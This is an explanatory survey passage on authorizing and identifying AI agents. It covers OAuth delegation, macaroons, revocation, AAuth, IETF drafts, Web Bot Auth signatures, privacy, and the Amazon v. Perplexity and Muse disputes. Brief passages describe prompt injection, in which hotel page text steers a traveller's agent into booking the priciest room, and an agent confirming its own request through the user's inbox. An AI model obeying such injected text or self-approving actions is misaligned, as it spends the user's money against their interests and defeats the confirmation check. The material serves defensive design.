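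Cryptography can enforce the rule without a call to the login server at every step. One method uses macaroons, tokens that Google researchers described in 2014. The airline keeps a secret key K and computes a signature s₀ = HMAC(K, id), where id identifies the token and HMAC is a keyed function that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. To add a restriction r₁, such as "this booking only", the main agent computes s₁ = HMAC(s₀, r₁) and gives the sub-agent r₁ and s₁, but not s₀. The sub-agent can add a restriction r₂ in the same way, but it can't remove r₁ without s₀. The airline uses K to repeat the calculation and checks every restriction. *Rethinking Access Control* describes a system, CAPMAS, that uses macaroons with agents. The survey adds that a model may choose the initial scope, and that the cryptography can't correct a bad choice, only stop the authority from growing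 afterwards.

The calculation also can't determine what a restriction means. Suppose the traveller has approved "change bookings", and the main agent tries to give a sub-agent no more than that authority at the hotel. The hotel offers a scope called `reservation:write`, which also covers cancellations and room upgrades. Whether this scope is a subset of what the traveller approved depends on what "change" meant, and the airline and the hotel may interpret it differently.

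RFC 9396 doesn't solve this. Lodderstedt and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard way to compare two permissions, even when both use their format. Permission to write may include permission to read in one API but not in another. A login server can apply its own rules to its own permissions, for instance to verify that a request to list bank accounts asks for less than an earlier approval to list accounts and see balances. No such rules exist across companies. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes that servers publish descriptions of their permission types. Software developers currently have to arrange these details privately with each service. With published descriptions, an agent could form a valid request to an unfamiliar hotel, but somebody would still have to decide whether the hotel's "modify" permission is broader than the airline's "change".

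Even with a shared vocabulary, limits on individual agents would not cap their total spending. If the main agent may spend €200, it can give each of its two sub-agents a €200 limit without breaking the chain rule, and together they can spend €400. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists limits on combined actions among the main unsolved problems. Bounded Agents, a system in *Rethinking Access Control*, keeps a session's history and budget together and admits actions one at a time. Otherwise, two simultaneous requests could both be approved against the same unspent €200. Such a system can only count the actions that pass through it.

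### The confused deputy

In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler that had permission to write to a company's billing file. A user who had no such permission told the compiler to save its debugging output under that file's name, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program that has authority for good reasons uses it for someone who lacks that authority.

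*Authorization Architectures* argues that agents bring the problem back because the person who makes a request, the model that chooses the action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that performs the action may all be separate. Suppose an agent provider runs a hotel sub-agent whose token gives access to the reservations of all the provider's customers. A customer enters another customer's reservation number, by mistake or on purpose, and the sub-agent changes that person's room. The hotel allows the change because the token is valid and comes from a sub-agent it trusts.

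The chain rule prevents this only if the sub-agent uses the authority passed down the chain with the request. If its token names this customer in `sub` and lists only this customer's reservation, the hotel can refuse. But if the sub-agent uses its own master token instead, the limits set earlier in the chain have no effect. Providers will be tempted to allow this because one broad token is much easier to manage than thousands of narrow ones.

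Narrow tokens help less when an agent uses its user's authority to benefit someone else. For example, text on a hotel's page might persuade a traveller's agent to book the most expensive room under the spending limit. The token covers the purchase, and the hotel has no reason to object. *Authorization Architectures* treats such prompt injection as a form of the confused deputy problem, and proposes that software check where the idea for an action came from as well as whether the agent has permission to take it.

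### Revocation along a chain

When the traveller withdraws permission from the main agent, its sub-agents may still hold working tokens. Under RFC 8693, a token exchange is a one-time event that doesn't tightly link the old token to the new one. The standard allows a login server to pass revocations along but doesn't require it.

If the traveller's token runs from 10:00 to 11:00 and the traveller revokes it at 10:05, an API that checks only signatures and expiry times will accept it for another 55 minutes. If a sub-agent exchanges it at 10:55 for a new one-hour token, using a second login server that doesn't check with the first, access lasts until 11:55. Each further exchange can add almost an hour. The second server can prevent these extensions by giving the new token the same expiry time as the old one. Shorter token lifetimes also help, but they require more renewals, and a long errand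 may stop halfway if a renewal fails.

Revocation can also remove access that should remain. If a couple's agents share a hotel sub-agent, one partner revoking access shouldn't stop the other's booking. *Rethinking Access Control* describes VERA, which treats the grants as a network and removes a single link, so a shared agent keeps its access as long as another valid path of grants leads to it. Neither approach reverses a flight change that has already gone through.

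### AAuth or more OAuth

Hardt proposes a new protocol, AAuth, to address these problems (draft version 09, July 2026). Each running copy of an agent gets its own identifier and signing key, and the agent provider publishes the information others need to verify them. The agent signs every request, so a stolen token is useless without the key. The signature also lets a guesthouse that has never dealt with the agent identify its provider, and the first request can serve as registration.

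The user chooses a person server, which represents them to services and handles consent. For a long errand, the agent writes a mission in ordinary language, such as "rebook the cancelled flight and the hotel for at most €200 extra in total". The user can question the agent before approving the mission on the person server. When the agent contacts the airline, the airline sends back a signed description of the access the agent needs. The agent takes this to the person server, which compares it with the mission and all the agent's earlier requests. If it fits, the person server issues a token for the airline or gets one from the airline's own access server. Services may also skip most of these steps and decide based on the agent's identity alone, which should make the protocol easier to adopt gradually.

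Because the same person server handles the hotel, it could detect the €215 if the requests include the prices. OAuth uses separate login servers, so no single one sees all the requests. The AAuth draft lets either a human or an AI judge whether a request fits the mission, because some decisions can't be reduced to fixed rules. This is more flexible than the approach of South and colleagues, who consider plain language too imprecise to be the only safeguard. If an AI does the judging, though, AAuth provides less certainty than a hard limit would.

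The person server would also learn a great deal about the user. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, contrasts knowing that someone looked at several airline sites with knowing that they need a flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview their employer doesn't know about. Under AAuth, the airline receives only a reference to the mission's text. Under RFC 9396, the airline sees the details in the token, but those may be only a price limit and a latest arrival time.

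The case for extending OAuth is mostly practical. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft whose authors include engineers at Amazon's cloud division, OpenAI and Okta, describes how to apply existing standards to agents and defines no new protocol. Some of AAuth's features already have counterparts in OAuth. DPoP ties tokens to keys, and *Workload Authorization Grant* (2026) would let a login server trust a platform once and then accept any agent it hosts without registering each one. That draft covers agents acting on their own behalf and leaves agents acting for users to other work.

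For the traveller's errand, extended OAuth looks sufficient at the airline, where the action is known and the limit is a number. AAuth is more useful when the agent doesn't yet know which businesses it will deal with. But the guesthouse would have to support AAuth, and in June Hardt counted three deployments, with four more on the way.

### The OAuth working group in 2026

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, lets anyone submit an Internet-Draft. A draft expires after six months, and an individual draft has no formal standing. If a working group adopts a draft, the group takes over responsibility for the text, and the draft's name begins with "draft-ietf" instead of "draft-" and an author's surname. An adopted draft may still never become a standard.

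The IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026) record that by 1 June George Fletcher had used Claude to find 32 drafts about agents and delegation from a six-month period, which he said was more than one person could read. Rifaat Shekh-Yusef, a co-chair of the group, said existing group documents would have priority and new ones needed people willing to implement them. Fletcher thought `sub` and `act` could not represent agents well enough. Hardt said OAuth lacked the right foundation but people it served should keep using it. Pieter Kasselman distinguished short-term repairs to existing systems from replacements that could take nearly a decade. The group was also revising its charter, partly to decide which of these problems it should handle.

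The group held a series of online meetings in September and October. According to Flanagan, the 14 September meeting covered a proposal to tie tokens to keys using a general standard for signing web requests, as an alternative to DPoP. At the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco, the OAuth group held a joint session with WIMSE, the group that works on identity for running software. Flanagan reports that they discussed whether a client identifier identifies a piece of software or one running copy of it, a distinction OAuth has not always drawn precisely. Sub-agents make the question harder because a service may have to identify which copy created which.

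Neither of the two proposals called AAuth has been adopted. According to Flanagan (2026), in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, Hardt's is now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, and the other, an unrelated draft by Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White, would extend OAuth. WIMSE has adopted a document on agents, the AI Identity Management System (AIMS). The OAuth group's adopted drafts, listed in *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet Drafts*, include OAuth 2.1, which would replace the 2012 standard. Adoption of an individual draft begins with a message asking the group whether to take it on. Shekh-Yusef (2026), in *Call for adoption*, asked the OAuth group this on 3 December about a setting that lets a login server announce that it requires DPoP.

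| Document | Purpose | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| RFC 8693 | Names user and agent in one token | Proposed Standard since January 2020 |
| RFC 9396 | Describes a single transaction | Proposed Standard since May 2023 |
| OAuth 2.1 | Replaces OAuth 2.0 | Adopted by the OAuth group |
| AIMS | Manages agents' identities | Adopted by WIMSE |
| DPoP setting | Announces that a server requires DPoP | Call for adoption, 3 December |
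| AAuth (Hardt) | New protocol for agents | Individual draft, now an input at the OpenID Foundation |
| AAuth (Rosenberg and White) | Extends OAuth | Individual draft |
| *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* | Fixes the meaning of `sub` and `act` | Individual draft |
| RAR metadata (Zehavi) | Publishes descriptions of permission types | Individual draft |

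## How a service recognises an agent and its user

A token that names both the user and the agent shows who is making a request, but an agent that browses the airline's website usually doesn't have one. The airline then has to work out from the web requests what is sending them. Cloudflare, which delivers and filters traffic for other companies' websites, reports in *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) that more than half of the traffic reaching those sites is now automated, and that AI agents are the fastest-growing part.

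### Names that anyone can use

Browsers and other web software send a line of text, the User-Agent, that names the software. The sender writes this line and nobody checks it, so a scraper can call itself Chrome. Honest agents sometimes do the same. Meunier and Major (2026) note in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that an agent built on Chromium, the software underneath Chrome, may need to present itself as Chromium for pages to display properly. Amazon has complained about agents that hide in this way.

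Many sites also publish a file called robots.txt, which lists the automated visitors that should keep away from certain pages. Compliance is voluntary, and a program can avoid a rule that applies to its name by changing the name. Nor can a site identify a visitor by the rules it follows, since a visitor that follows the rules for one company's crawler may belong to someone else.

IP addresses are harder to fake, but cloud companies rent them out, so an address may reveal only which cloud the agent runs in. An agent provider could instead agree on a password with each site, which works for a few partners but not for a guesthouse that the agent has just found.

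### How a signed request works

Web Bot Auth replaces the self-declared name with a signature. It builds on HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421, February 2024), a general standard for signing parts of a web request. The agent provider creates a private key, which it keeps, and a matching public key, which it publishes in a directory at a fixed address on its own domain. When the traveller's agent asks for a new flight, its request might look like this (the names are invented and the long values shortened):

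```
POST /bookings/K7QX2M/change HTTP/1.1
Host: www.airline.example
Content-Digest: sha-256=:X48E9q...:
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agentprovider.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
    "content-digest" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1796464800;expires=1796465100;
    keyid="NFcWBst6...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:YWdlbnQt...:
```

`Signature-Agent` gives the address of the provider's directory. `Signature-Input` lists what the signature covers, which here is the type of request, the airline's domain, the page's path, a digest of the request's contents (including the chosen flight) and the directory's address. This signature expires after five minutes.

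The airline fetches the directory, or uses a saved copy, and picks the key that matches `keyid`. It then reassembles the covered parts from the request and checks the signature against them. It also has to compare the digest with the contents, which would expose any change made to the flight details in transit. The guesthouse can do all this the first time the agent contacts it. Sites can also leave the checking to a company that handles their traffic, such as Cloudflare.

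A check can fail because the signature is wrong, or it can be inconclusive because the directory is unreachable. Meunier and Major advise services to distinguish between these cases. Otherwise, an outage at one provider would make all its agents look like impostors.

A signature must cover at least the service's domain and the `Signature-Agent` entry. If it covers only those, it works for any page and any contents on that domain until it expires. Someone who copied such a signature from a leaked log could pass off their own requests to the airline as the provider's. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of at most 24 hours, which still leaves plenty of time to misuse a copied signature. An airline that wants more protection can ask the agent for a new signature that includes a single-use number.

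The protocol has no way to revoke a stolen key. The provider can remove the key from its directory, but services keep accepting it until their saved copies expire. In the draft's sample directory, copies can last a day.

### What a valid signature shows

If the signature is valid, the airline knows that someone holding a key published at agentprovider.example signed those parts of the request. Meunier and Major state that this does not establish who operates the agent, whether it is benign, or whether anyone authorised the request. Anyone can register a domain, publish a key and produce valid signatures, so a provider with a bad reputation can start again at a new domain.

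Web Bot Auth is meant for honest providers that want services to recognise them from one visit to the next. A signature is therefore most useful when the service has dealt with the signer's address before, or trusts somebody who has. Cloudflare keeps its own list of approved signers. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* objects that providers must apply, satisfy Cloudflare's policy and reach a minimum volume of traffic, and that Cloudflare drops them if they become inactive. These conditions are harder for a small provider to meet than for Meta. Services can also rely on Visa and Mastercard, whose schemes use Web Bot Auth to verify shopping agents registered with a payment network, according to Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce*.

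The signature usually identifies a platform, even when a person is directing the agent. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* defines "signed agents" as agents that end users generally direct, though the infrastructure or remote browser signs their requests. If Alice's agent uses another company's remote browser, both can sign the same request, and the browser's signature can cover the agent's. The browser's signature then shows that it forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act or that Alice authorised either of them.

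Most web requests are unsigned, so a missing signature is no evidence that the sender is a human, a machine or someone trying to hide.

Web Bot Auth is still a draft, although companies already use it. On 1 September 2026, the IETF's Web Bot Auth working group took over an individual draft by Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google and issued it as version 00 of a group document, which is intended to become a standard. This version expires on 5 March 2027. It leaves delegation to a separate specification.

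### Provider, software, running copy and user

When an agent asks to change a traveller's flight, the airline might want to identify the company that runs the agent, the software, the particular copy that is running, or the traveller, and each requires different evidence.

Web Bot Auth mainly identifies the provider. It can also distinguish two of a provider's products if the provider gives each its own keys and directory, but the airline has to trust the provider about which software uses each key. *AI Identity* points out that the document describing a model's training and test results gives no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model matches it. Hidden instructions on a web page can also change how an agent behaves without changing its credentials.

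Thousands of copies of one agent may be running at once. Cloud systems can issue each copy a short-lived certificate that identifies the process sending a request, but not what that process will do next. *AI Identity* cites a finding that only 21.9% of organisations treat their own agents as having separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys.

A service needs a login or a delegated token to identify the user. Web Bot Auth doesn't identify users, and Meunier and Major warn against tying a signing key to a person.

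| Purpose | What the service has to identify |
|---|---|
| Limit the number of requests, or set a policy for one company's agents | Provider |
| Work around a known fault in one agent product | Software, including its version |
| Stop a copy that is stuck in a loop | Running copy |
| Open a booking, pay a refund or ban an abusive customer | User |
| Give stranded passengers a discount | Possibly nobody, if the agent can prove that its user holds a ticket |

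Tracing a mistake may require all four, along with audit records of what each party did. Flanagan thinks liability may be the most compelling reason to identify agents. But she argues that a service may not need to identify an agent for some purposes, and that an agent can prove its authority without revealing who granted it.

### One account behind a shared agent

A signature that names only the provider doesn't let a service tell the provider's users apart. Suppose thousands of people reach an airline through the same agent, and one of them uses it to abuse refunds. If the airline can identify only the provider, it has to tolerate the abuse or block everyone who uses the agent.

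Cloudflare recognises users by a Hashed User ID, which Lee introduced earlier in 2026 in *Announcing Cloudflare Account Abuse Protection* as a defence against fraud by both people and bots. When someone logs in to a site that uses the feature, Cloudflare computes a scrambled identifier from the username and the site's domain. The same username on the same site always gives the same identifier, and Cloudflare does not store the username itself. The site can then see how active an account is and which countries it logs in from, and can block the account even if its IP address keeps changing. An abuser can still open a new account, but Lee argues that repeatedly creating credible accounts is much harder than switching IP addresses.

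In November 2026, Cloudflare applied this to agents. Rijo (2026) reports in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that a site can now act against one abusive user without blocking everyone else who uses the same agent.

The identifier depends on a login, so a service can't use it to tell apart users who search for flights without logging in. It also identifies the account, not the person using it, so a thief with the right password has the same identifier as the owner. A login from an unusual country may be a sign of theft, but it is weaker evidence when agents log in for users, because a legitimate user's agent may run in a data centre abroad.

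### Who bears the costs

In Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), which accompanied the November announcement, Bryan Becker lists 14 problems that agents create for site operators. As Rijo summarises it, the site bears the loss when a customer disputes an agent's purchase, when someone abuses a password, or when an agent reads an article and nobody sees the advertisements. Becker argues that users and sites should keep the same business relationship and security responsibilities whether or not an intermediary stands between them.

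Long before AI agents, intermediaries such as VPNs hid visitors' addresses, and a site could block them and ask visitors to switch them off. Becker argues that this stops working once most visitors come through agents, though he doesn't say how much traffic comes from agents now or when it might overtake human browsing. Cloudflare has announced a Trusted Agent Delegation coalition to take the work to standards bodies, but has not named its members.

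Cloudflare sells these controls to websites, so it has an interest in describing the problem from their side. The argument is strongest for disputed purchases and stolen passwords, where knowing the account would help a site investigate. It is weaker for advertising, because recognising the traveller doesn't mean the traveller sees the advertisements. The site would still have to charge for access, accept the lost advertising revenue or block the agent. Cloudflare's new controls let a site block agents only on pages with advertisements.

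According to slides about Google's reCAPTCHA from a 2025 IETF meeting, sites want customers, including those who come through agents, but anti-abuse systems currently stand in the way. Those systems treat automation as a sign of abuse, which gives honest agents a reason to identify themselves. But an agent that identifies itself by signing is also easier to block, so providers have little reason to sign unless services treat signed agents better.

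### Linking a person's errands

If agents had to present a stable identifier for their user everywhere, services could combine what they know about that user. Flanagan's examples of what people might ask an agent to help with include finding affordable housing, managing an illness, navigating websites with a disability, and looking for a new contract without telling current clients. Each service would see only one of these tasks, but a data broker could use the shared identifier to link them.

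A service can recognise a user by an identifier other than a name. Fortune (2026) describes a Cloudflare service from August that gives a user a permanent web address, which the user can assign to several agents so that merchants know whom the agents represent. Users can stay pseudonymous, but using the same pseudonym at every shop connects all their purchases, and one delivery address is enough to attach a name to them.

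The usual technical solution is to give each service a different identifier for the same user. OpenID Connect has offered this option for logins since 2014. The agent provider keeps a secret key K and computes, for example, HMAC(K, user + "airline.example") for the airline and HMAC(K, user + "hotel.example") for the hotel. The airline sees the same value on every visit, so it can recognise a returning customer, but neither business can calculate the other's value. If the provider used an ordinary hash without a key, anyone with a list of email addresses could hash each one and look for matches. Cloudflare's Hashed User IDs also differ from site to site.

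This works well when a service needs only to recognise a repeat visitor. It helps the traveller much less, because the airline and the hotel both need a real name, and probably an email address and a card, which they can use to link the two bookings.

Services can also use timing to link a user's activity. Suppose one provider's agents change 1,440 bookings a day at a hotel chain, or about one a minute. If the airline and the chain compared logs, they would find about five hotel changes in the five minutes after a flight change at 10:03, and the city and dates would probably narrow these down to one. If each user's copy of the agent had its own signing key and used it everywhere for months, services could also track the user by that key. Meunier and Major recommend avoiding long-lived, globally unique keys where possible. A key that all of a provider's users share is better for privacy, but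 it doesn't let services tell those users apart, which is what Hashed User IDs are meant to do.

Using a separate identifier for a user at each service protects the user's privacy from the services but not from the agent provider, which knows about every errand anyway. Whoever creates the identifiers can also connect them. Separate identifiers also protect people who misbehave. If one hotel bans a customer for fraud, the customer arrives at the next with a clean record, and the hotels can't warn each other without some way to link the customer's two identifiers.

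### Agents that don't declare themselves

All of these methods need the agent's cooperation, or at least a visible intermediary. Becker's paper deals mainly with cloud-based agents and treats agents on the user's own device separately. Loosemore's "Know Your Agent" argument starts from the possibility that many agents will never announce themselves and will look like ordinary customers. Monitoring for unusual behaviour may sometimes suggest that a machine is clicking, but it can't reliably establish whether the traveller asked the machine to do so.

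He therefore advises services to prepare for two futures. If agents provide evidence, a service can run all three of his checks. If many agents are practically indistinguishable from people, it has to rely on limiting the action, whoever performs it. For example, the airline might let any logged-in session search for flights but ask for confirmation before sending a refund to a new bank account.

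This fits with Cloudflare's observation that there are "wanted bots" and "unwanted humans", so knowing which one is visiting tells a service little about whether to allow the visit. A limit on refunds also stops a human thief, but everyone has to put up with it. If the airline can't tell agents from people, it must also ask people booking for themselves to confirm, and it will lose some sales if it asks too often.

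A request for confirmation also has to reach the person. If the airline emails a code and the agent can read the traveller's inbox, the agent can confirm its own request. Approval on a separate phone, which the traveller unlocks with a fingerprint, is safer as long as the agent doesn't control that phone.

Loosemore draws much of his evidence from early payment schemes, where a signed instruction, a restricted means of payment and a record can work together. He doesn't know whether the approach will carry over to benefits, health or housing. A bank can cap a payment at €200, but it is less clear what a housing office could cap when an agent files an application with a wrong answer.

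## Whether a service may refuse a user's agent

In the United States a service can generally block an agent by technical means, and it can forbid agents in the terms its users accept. It is less clear whether it can also use computer-hacking law against the company behind an agent that gets in anyway. On 4 August 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that Amazon probably couldn't use that law against the AI company Perplexity, whose agent works through a browser on the user's own computer. Amazon has since blocked Meta's agent Muse, which works from Meta's cloud, and the court's reasoning fits that arrangement much less well.

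### What each side wants to protect

Amazon says agents should work openly and in coordination with the businesses they visit. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon blocks Perplexity from sending its AI agents to purchase goods* (2025) also reports Amazon's argument that replacing human shoppers with agents would make the customer's experience worse. Amazon's terms of service go further and require agents to identify themselves and keep to the public parts of the site, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). An agent that obeyed those terms could compare prices but couldn't log in to the user's account.

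Publishers have more at stake than shops in some respects. The News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents over 2,200 American publishers, filed a brief supporting Amazon. The Alliance argues that a subscriber who hands over a password can't authorise another company to enter the publisher's system, particularly after the publisher has refused. An agent that logs in to a shop can see payment details, addresses and past orders. The Alliance also says that some publishers earn commission only when a human reader follows a link and buys something, and that advertisers pay more for an audience that the publisher can show to be human.

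That last argument applies less directly to Amazon, because a purchase by an agent is still a sale. But Amazon also sells advertising, and an agent that ignores sponsored listings would bring in the sale without the advertising revenue. Perplexity emphasized Amazon's advertising interest on appeal, arguing that Amazon wanted to stifle competition, promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads, according to *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026).

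Perplexity mainly argued that the agent is the user's software. It compared the agent to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and card number at checkout without anyone thinking Apple has visited the shop. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, took a similar view in a brief filed with Mozilla and others. So did the American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute. The institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents* says the two groups urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws.

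Amazon's own conduct weakens its case on principle. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, points out that Amazon's "Buy for Me" feature completes purchases on other retailers' sites for Amazon's customers. If any site could expose an agent provider to federal liability just by objecting, those retailers could do it to Amazon. Amazon's security concerns may still be valid, and a shop could reasonably send out agents while being careful about which ones it lets in.

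### From a warning to an injunction

SiliconANGLE reports that Amazon asked Perplexity to stop using agents around late 2024, and that Perplexity agreed but started again in 2025 when it released Comet, the AI browser in the lawsuit. Comet runs on the user's computer, much as Chrome does, and includes an optional agent called the Assistant.

The dispute centred on the User-Agent line, which identifies the software making a web request. Amazon wanted Comet to declare when the Assistant was active, which would have let Amazon block it, but Perplexity declined. Amazon initially identified and blocked the Assistant, and the companies disagree about whether Perplexity then knowingly changed the line to get round the block.

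Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking law, and its Californian counterpart. Congress passed the original version in 1984 to protect government and financial computers, and later extended it to almost any computer connected to interstate commerce. It is mainly a criminal statute, but a company can also sue under it. To win on the provision at issue, Amazon had to show that Perplexity:

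1. intentionally accessed a computer,
2. without authorisation, or beyond what it was authorised to do,
3. and so obtained information
4. from a protected computer,
5. causing losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal court in San Francisco, granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies during a case. She had earlier indicated that the decision was close. In her short written order, she found strong evidence that Comet entered password-protected accounts with the user's permission but without Amazon's. She also accepted that Amazon had spent well over $5,000. This included staff time building tools to block Comet, which helped Amazon show the loss it needed to sue.

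The injunction never took effect. Chesney suspended it for a week so that Perplexity could appeal, and two judges of the Ninth Circuit appeals court then put it on hold. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported the decision on 17 March, the day the ban was due to begin.

### The Power Ventures precedent

Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. Power ran a website that let people see their contacts from several social networks on one page. It rewarded users for inviting others, and the campaign caused promotional messages to go out to their friends inside Facebook. Power carried on after Facebook sent it a cease-and-desist letter, and the court held Power liable under the CFAA.

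The court reasoned that Power needed permission from both the users, who controlled their own data and pages, and Facebook, which stored the data on its servers. Once Facebook had clearly withdrawn its permission, the users' consent was no longer enough. Applied to agents, this rule would give every service a veto. Even if the traveller had approved the rebooking in detail, the airline could write to the agent's provider to withdraw permission, and the agent's next visit could then be grounds for a hacking claim. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), another law firm's summary, describes Chesney's order as extending that principle to AI agents.

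### The Ninth Circuit's reasoning

In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Smith (2026) concluded that it was the user who had accessed Amazon's computers, so the appeals court did not reach the question of permission.

The answer depends on how Comet works. When a user asks for a product on Amazon, the Assistant sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The browser on the user's computer then makes the requests to Amazon, and Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon directly.

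The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, which means a person or a company. Smith therefore held that the Assistant, as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", couldn't itself access Amazon under the statute. Smith then considered whether Perplexity gained access by using the tool. In *Van Buren* (2021), the Supreme Court had described access as entering a computer system or part of one. Smith found that receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not, by themselves, amount to entering.

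Amazon had argued that Perplexity's servers direct the Assistant, so its actions are Perplexity's. This objection is serious, because if a criminal uses a hijacked laptop to break into a bank's system, the criminal has broken in, not the laptop's owner, even though the laptop makes the connection. But Comet's users ask for the visit, and their request seems to matter as much as whose computer connects to the service.

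Smith also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts interpret ambiguous criminal statutes in the defendant's favor. Amazon's reading could have made users criminally liable for conspiring with Perplexity or helping it, and he doubted that Congress intended this. The claim under California law failed for the same reason, although that law defines access more broadly.

*Power Ventures* remained good law. Smith noted that the court in 2016 had assumed that Power accessed Facebook and had focused its analysis on authorisation. A 2022 district court case, *Meta v. BrandTotal*, was closer to Perplexity's side but also differed from Perplexity's case, because BrandTotal's browser extension only recorded what users saw in their normal use of Facebook.

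| Software | What it did | What contacted the service | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power Ventures | Caused messages to go out on Facebook | Power, as the court assumed | Liable under the CFAA (2016) |
| BrandTotal's extension | Recorded pages that users opened | The user's browser | No CFAA liability for this conduct (2022) |
| Perplexity's Assistant | Navigated and shopped on request | The user's browser, steered by Perplexity | Amazon unlikely to succeed (August 2026) |
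| Meta's Muse | Browses and shops on request | A browser in Meta's cloud | Blocked by Amazon (September 2026) |

The panel also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon said the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery option. Smith considered this harm abstract and thought it unclear how far users would hold the Assistant responsible, since they had chosen to use it. Only one of the security risks in the declaration by Amazon's expert involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon.

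### What Amazon can still do

The ruling doesn't require Amazon to admit anyone's agent. Smith limited it to the meaning of access under the two hacking laws and to the facts presented, and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs. According to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that the court also didn't decide whether Perplexity lacked authorisation or whether Amazon's losses counted. Because this was an appeal over a preliminary injunction, Amazon could still win the case with better evidence.

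Relying on terms of service moves the dispute towards users. Amazon can close the account of someone who sends in a forbidden agent, though Wu found nothing in the record to suggest it had done so to any Comet user. An airline could do the same to a traveller, who might lose access to bookings over a clause they had never read. In comments published with *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the law professor Eric Goldman worries that more such clauses would create legal risks for ordinary browsing. He also asks why the law shouldn't support a site that has stated its wishes so clearly. In this view, sites need some power to exclude attackers but will probably claim more than they need.

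Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit on 18 August to rehear the case before a larger group of judges. In its petition, quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses To Ban Perplexity Shopping Agent* (2026), Amazon said that the ruling had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents". The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

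The case then went back to the lower court, where Amazon amended its complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's allegation that Perplexity made a statement to the Ninth Circuit that was contradicted by the activity of its own servers. The August ruling rests heavily on the finding that those servers don't contact Amazon directly, so evidence that they do would remove much of the ruling's factual basis.

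### Muse and other agents in the cloud

News that Amazon had blocked Meta's AI agent, Muse, came late on 20 September 2026, twelve days after Meta launched it. Amazon had first asked Meta to remove Amazon's site from Muse entirely, citing security, privacy and transparency, according to *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026). MediaPost's *Amazon Blocks Shoppers From Using New Meta Agent* (2026) reports that Meta refused. A few days after the news of the block, TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon planned to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

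Amazon needed no court order to block Muse. If Meta got around the block, a legal dispute like Perplexity's would arise, and Meta would be in a weaker position than Perplexity because Muse's browser runs in the cloud, so Meta's own computers contact the shop. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), agents carry more legal risk when they don't use the user's computer as a relay. Meta has also received a clear request to stay away, as Power had.

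Smith left open whether a provider might control its agent so closely that the provider itself gains entry. Muse's safety design could count against Meta on this question, because Meta's Sentinel program has to approve everything the agent sends to the internet. It would be odd if a safeguard against hijacking increased the provider's liability for hacking.

Other parts of the reasoning would still help Meta. Like the Assistant, Muse is not a person. Its users also ask for the visits, and they would face the same risk of criminal liability if a court treated those visits as hacking. Goldman mentions a copyright case in which Cablevision offered customers a video recorder that ran on the company's equipment. The court held that the customers made the recordings, because they pressed the button. A machine's location therefore needn't determine who is legally acting. But Goldman also cites *Ticketmaster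 v. RMG* (2007), in which a company supplied ticket brokers with buying software and, on Goldman's reading, passed their requests through its own internet addresses to avoid blocks. Ticketmaster won on several legal theories.

Wu proposes to ignore the location and ask whom the agent was acting for. A provider whose agent follows the user's instructions would presumptively share the user's right of access. It would lose that protection if it used the visit for its own purposes, for example if an agent sent to rebook one flight also copied hundreds of fares into the provider's price database. Wu finds support in *Oracle v. Rimini Street* (2018). Rimini used automated tools to download support files for Oracle's customers in a way Oracle's terms prohibited, and the Ninth Circuit held that this didn't violate California's hacking law because the customers were entitled to the files.

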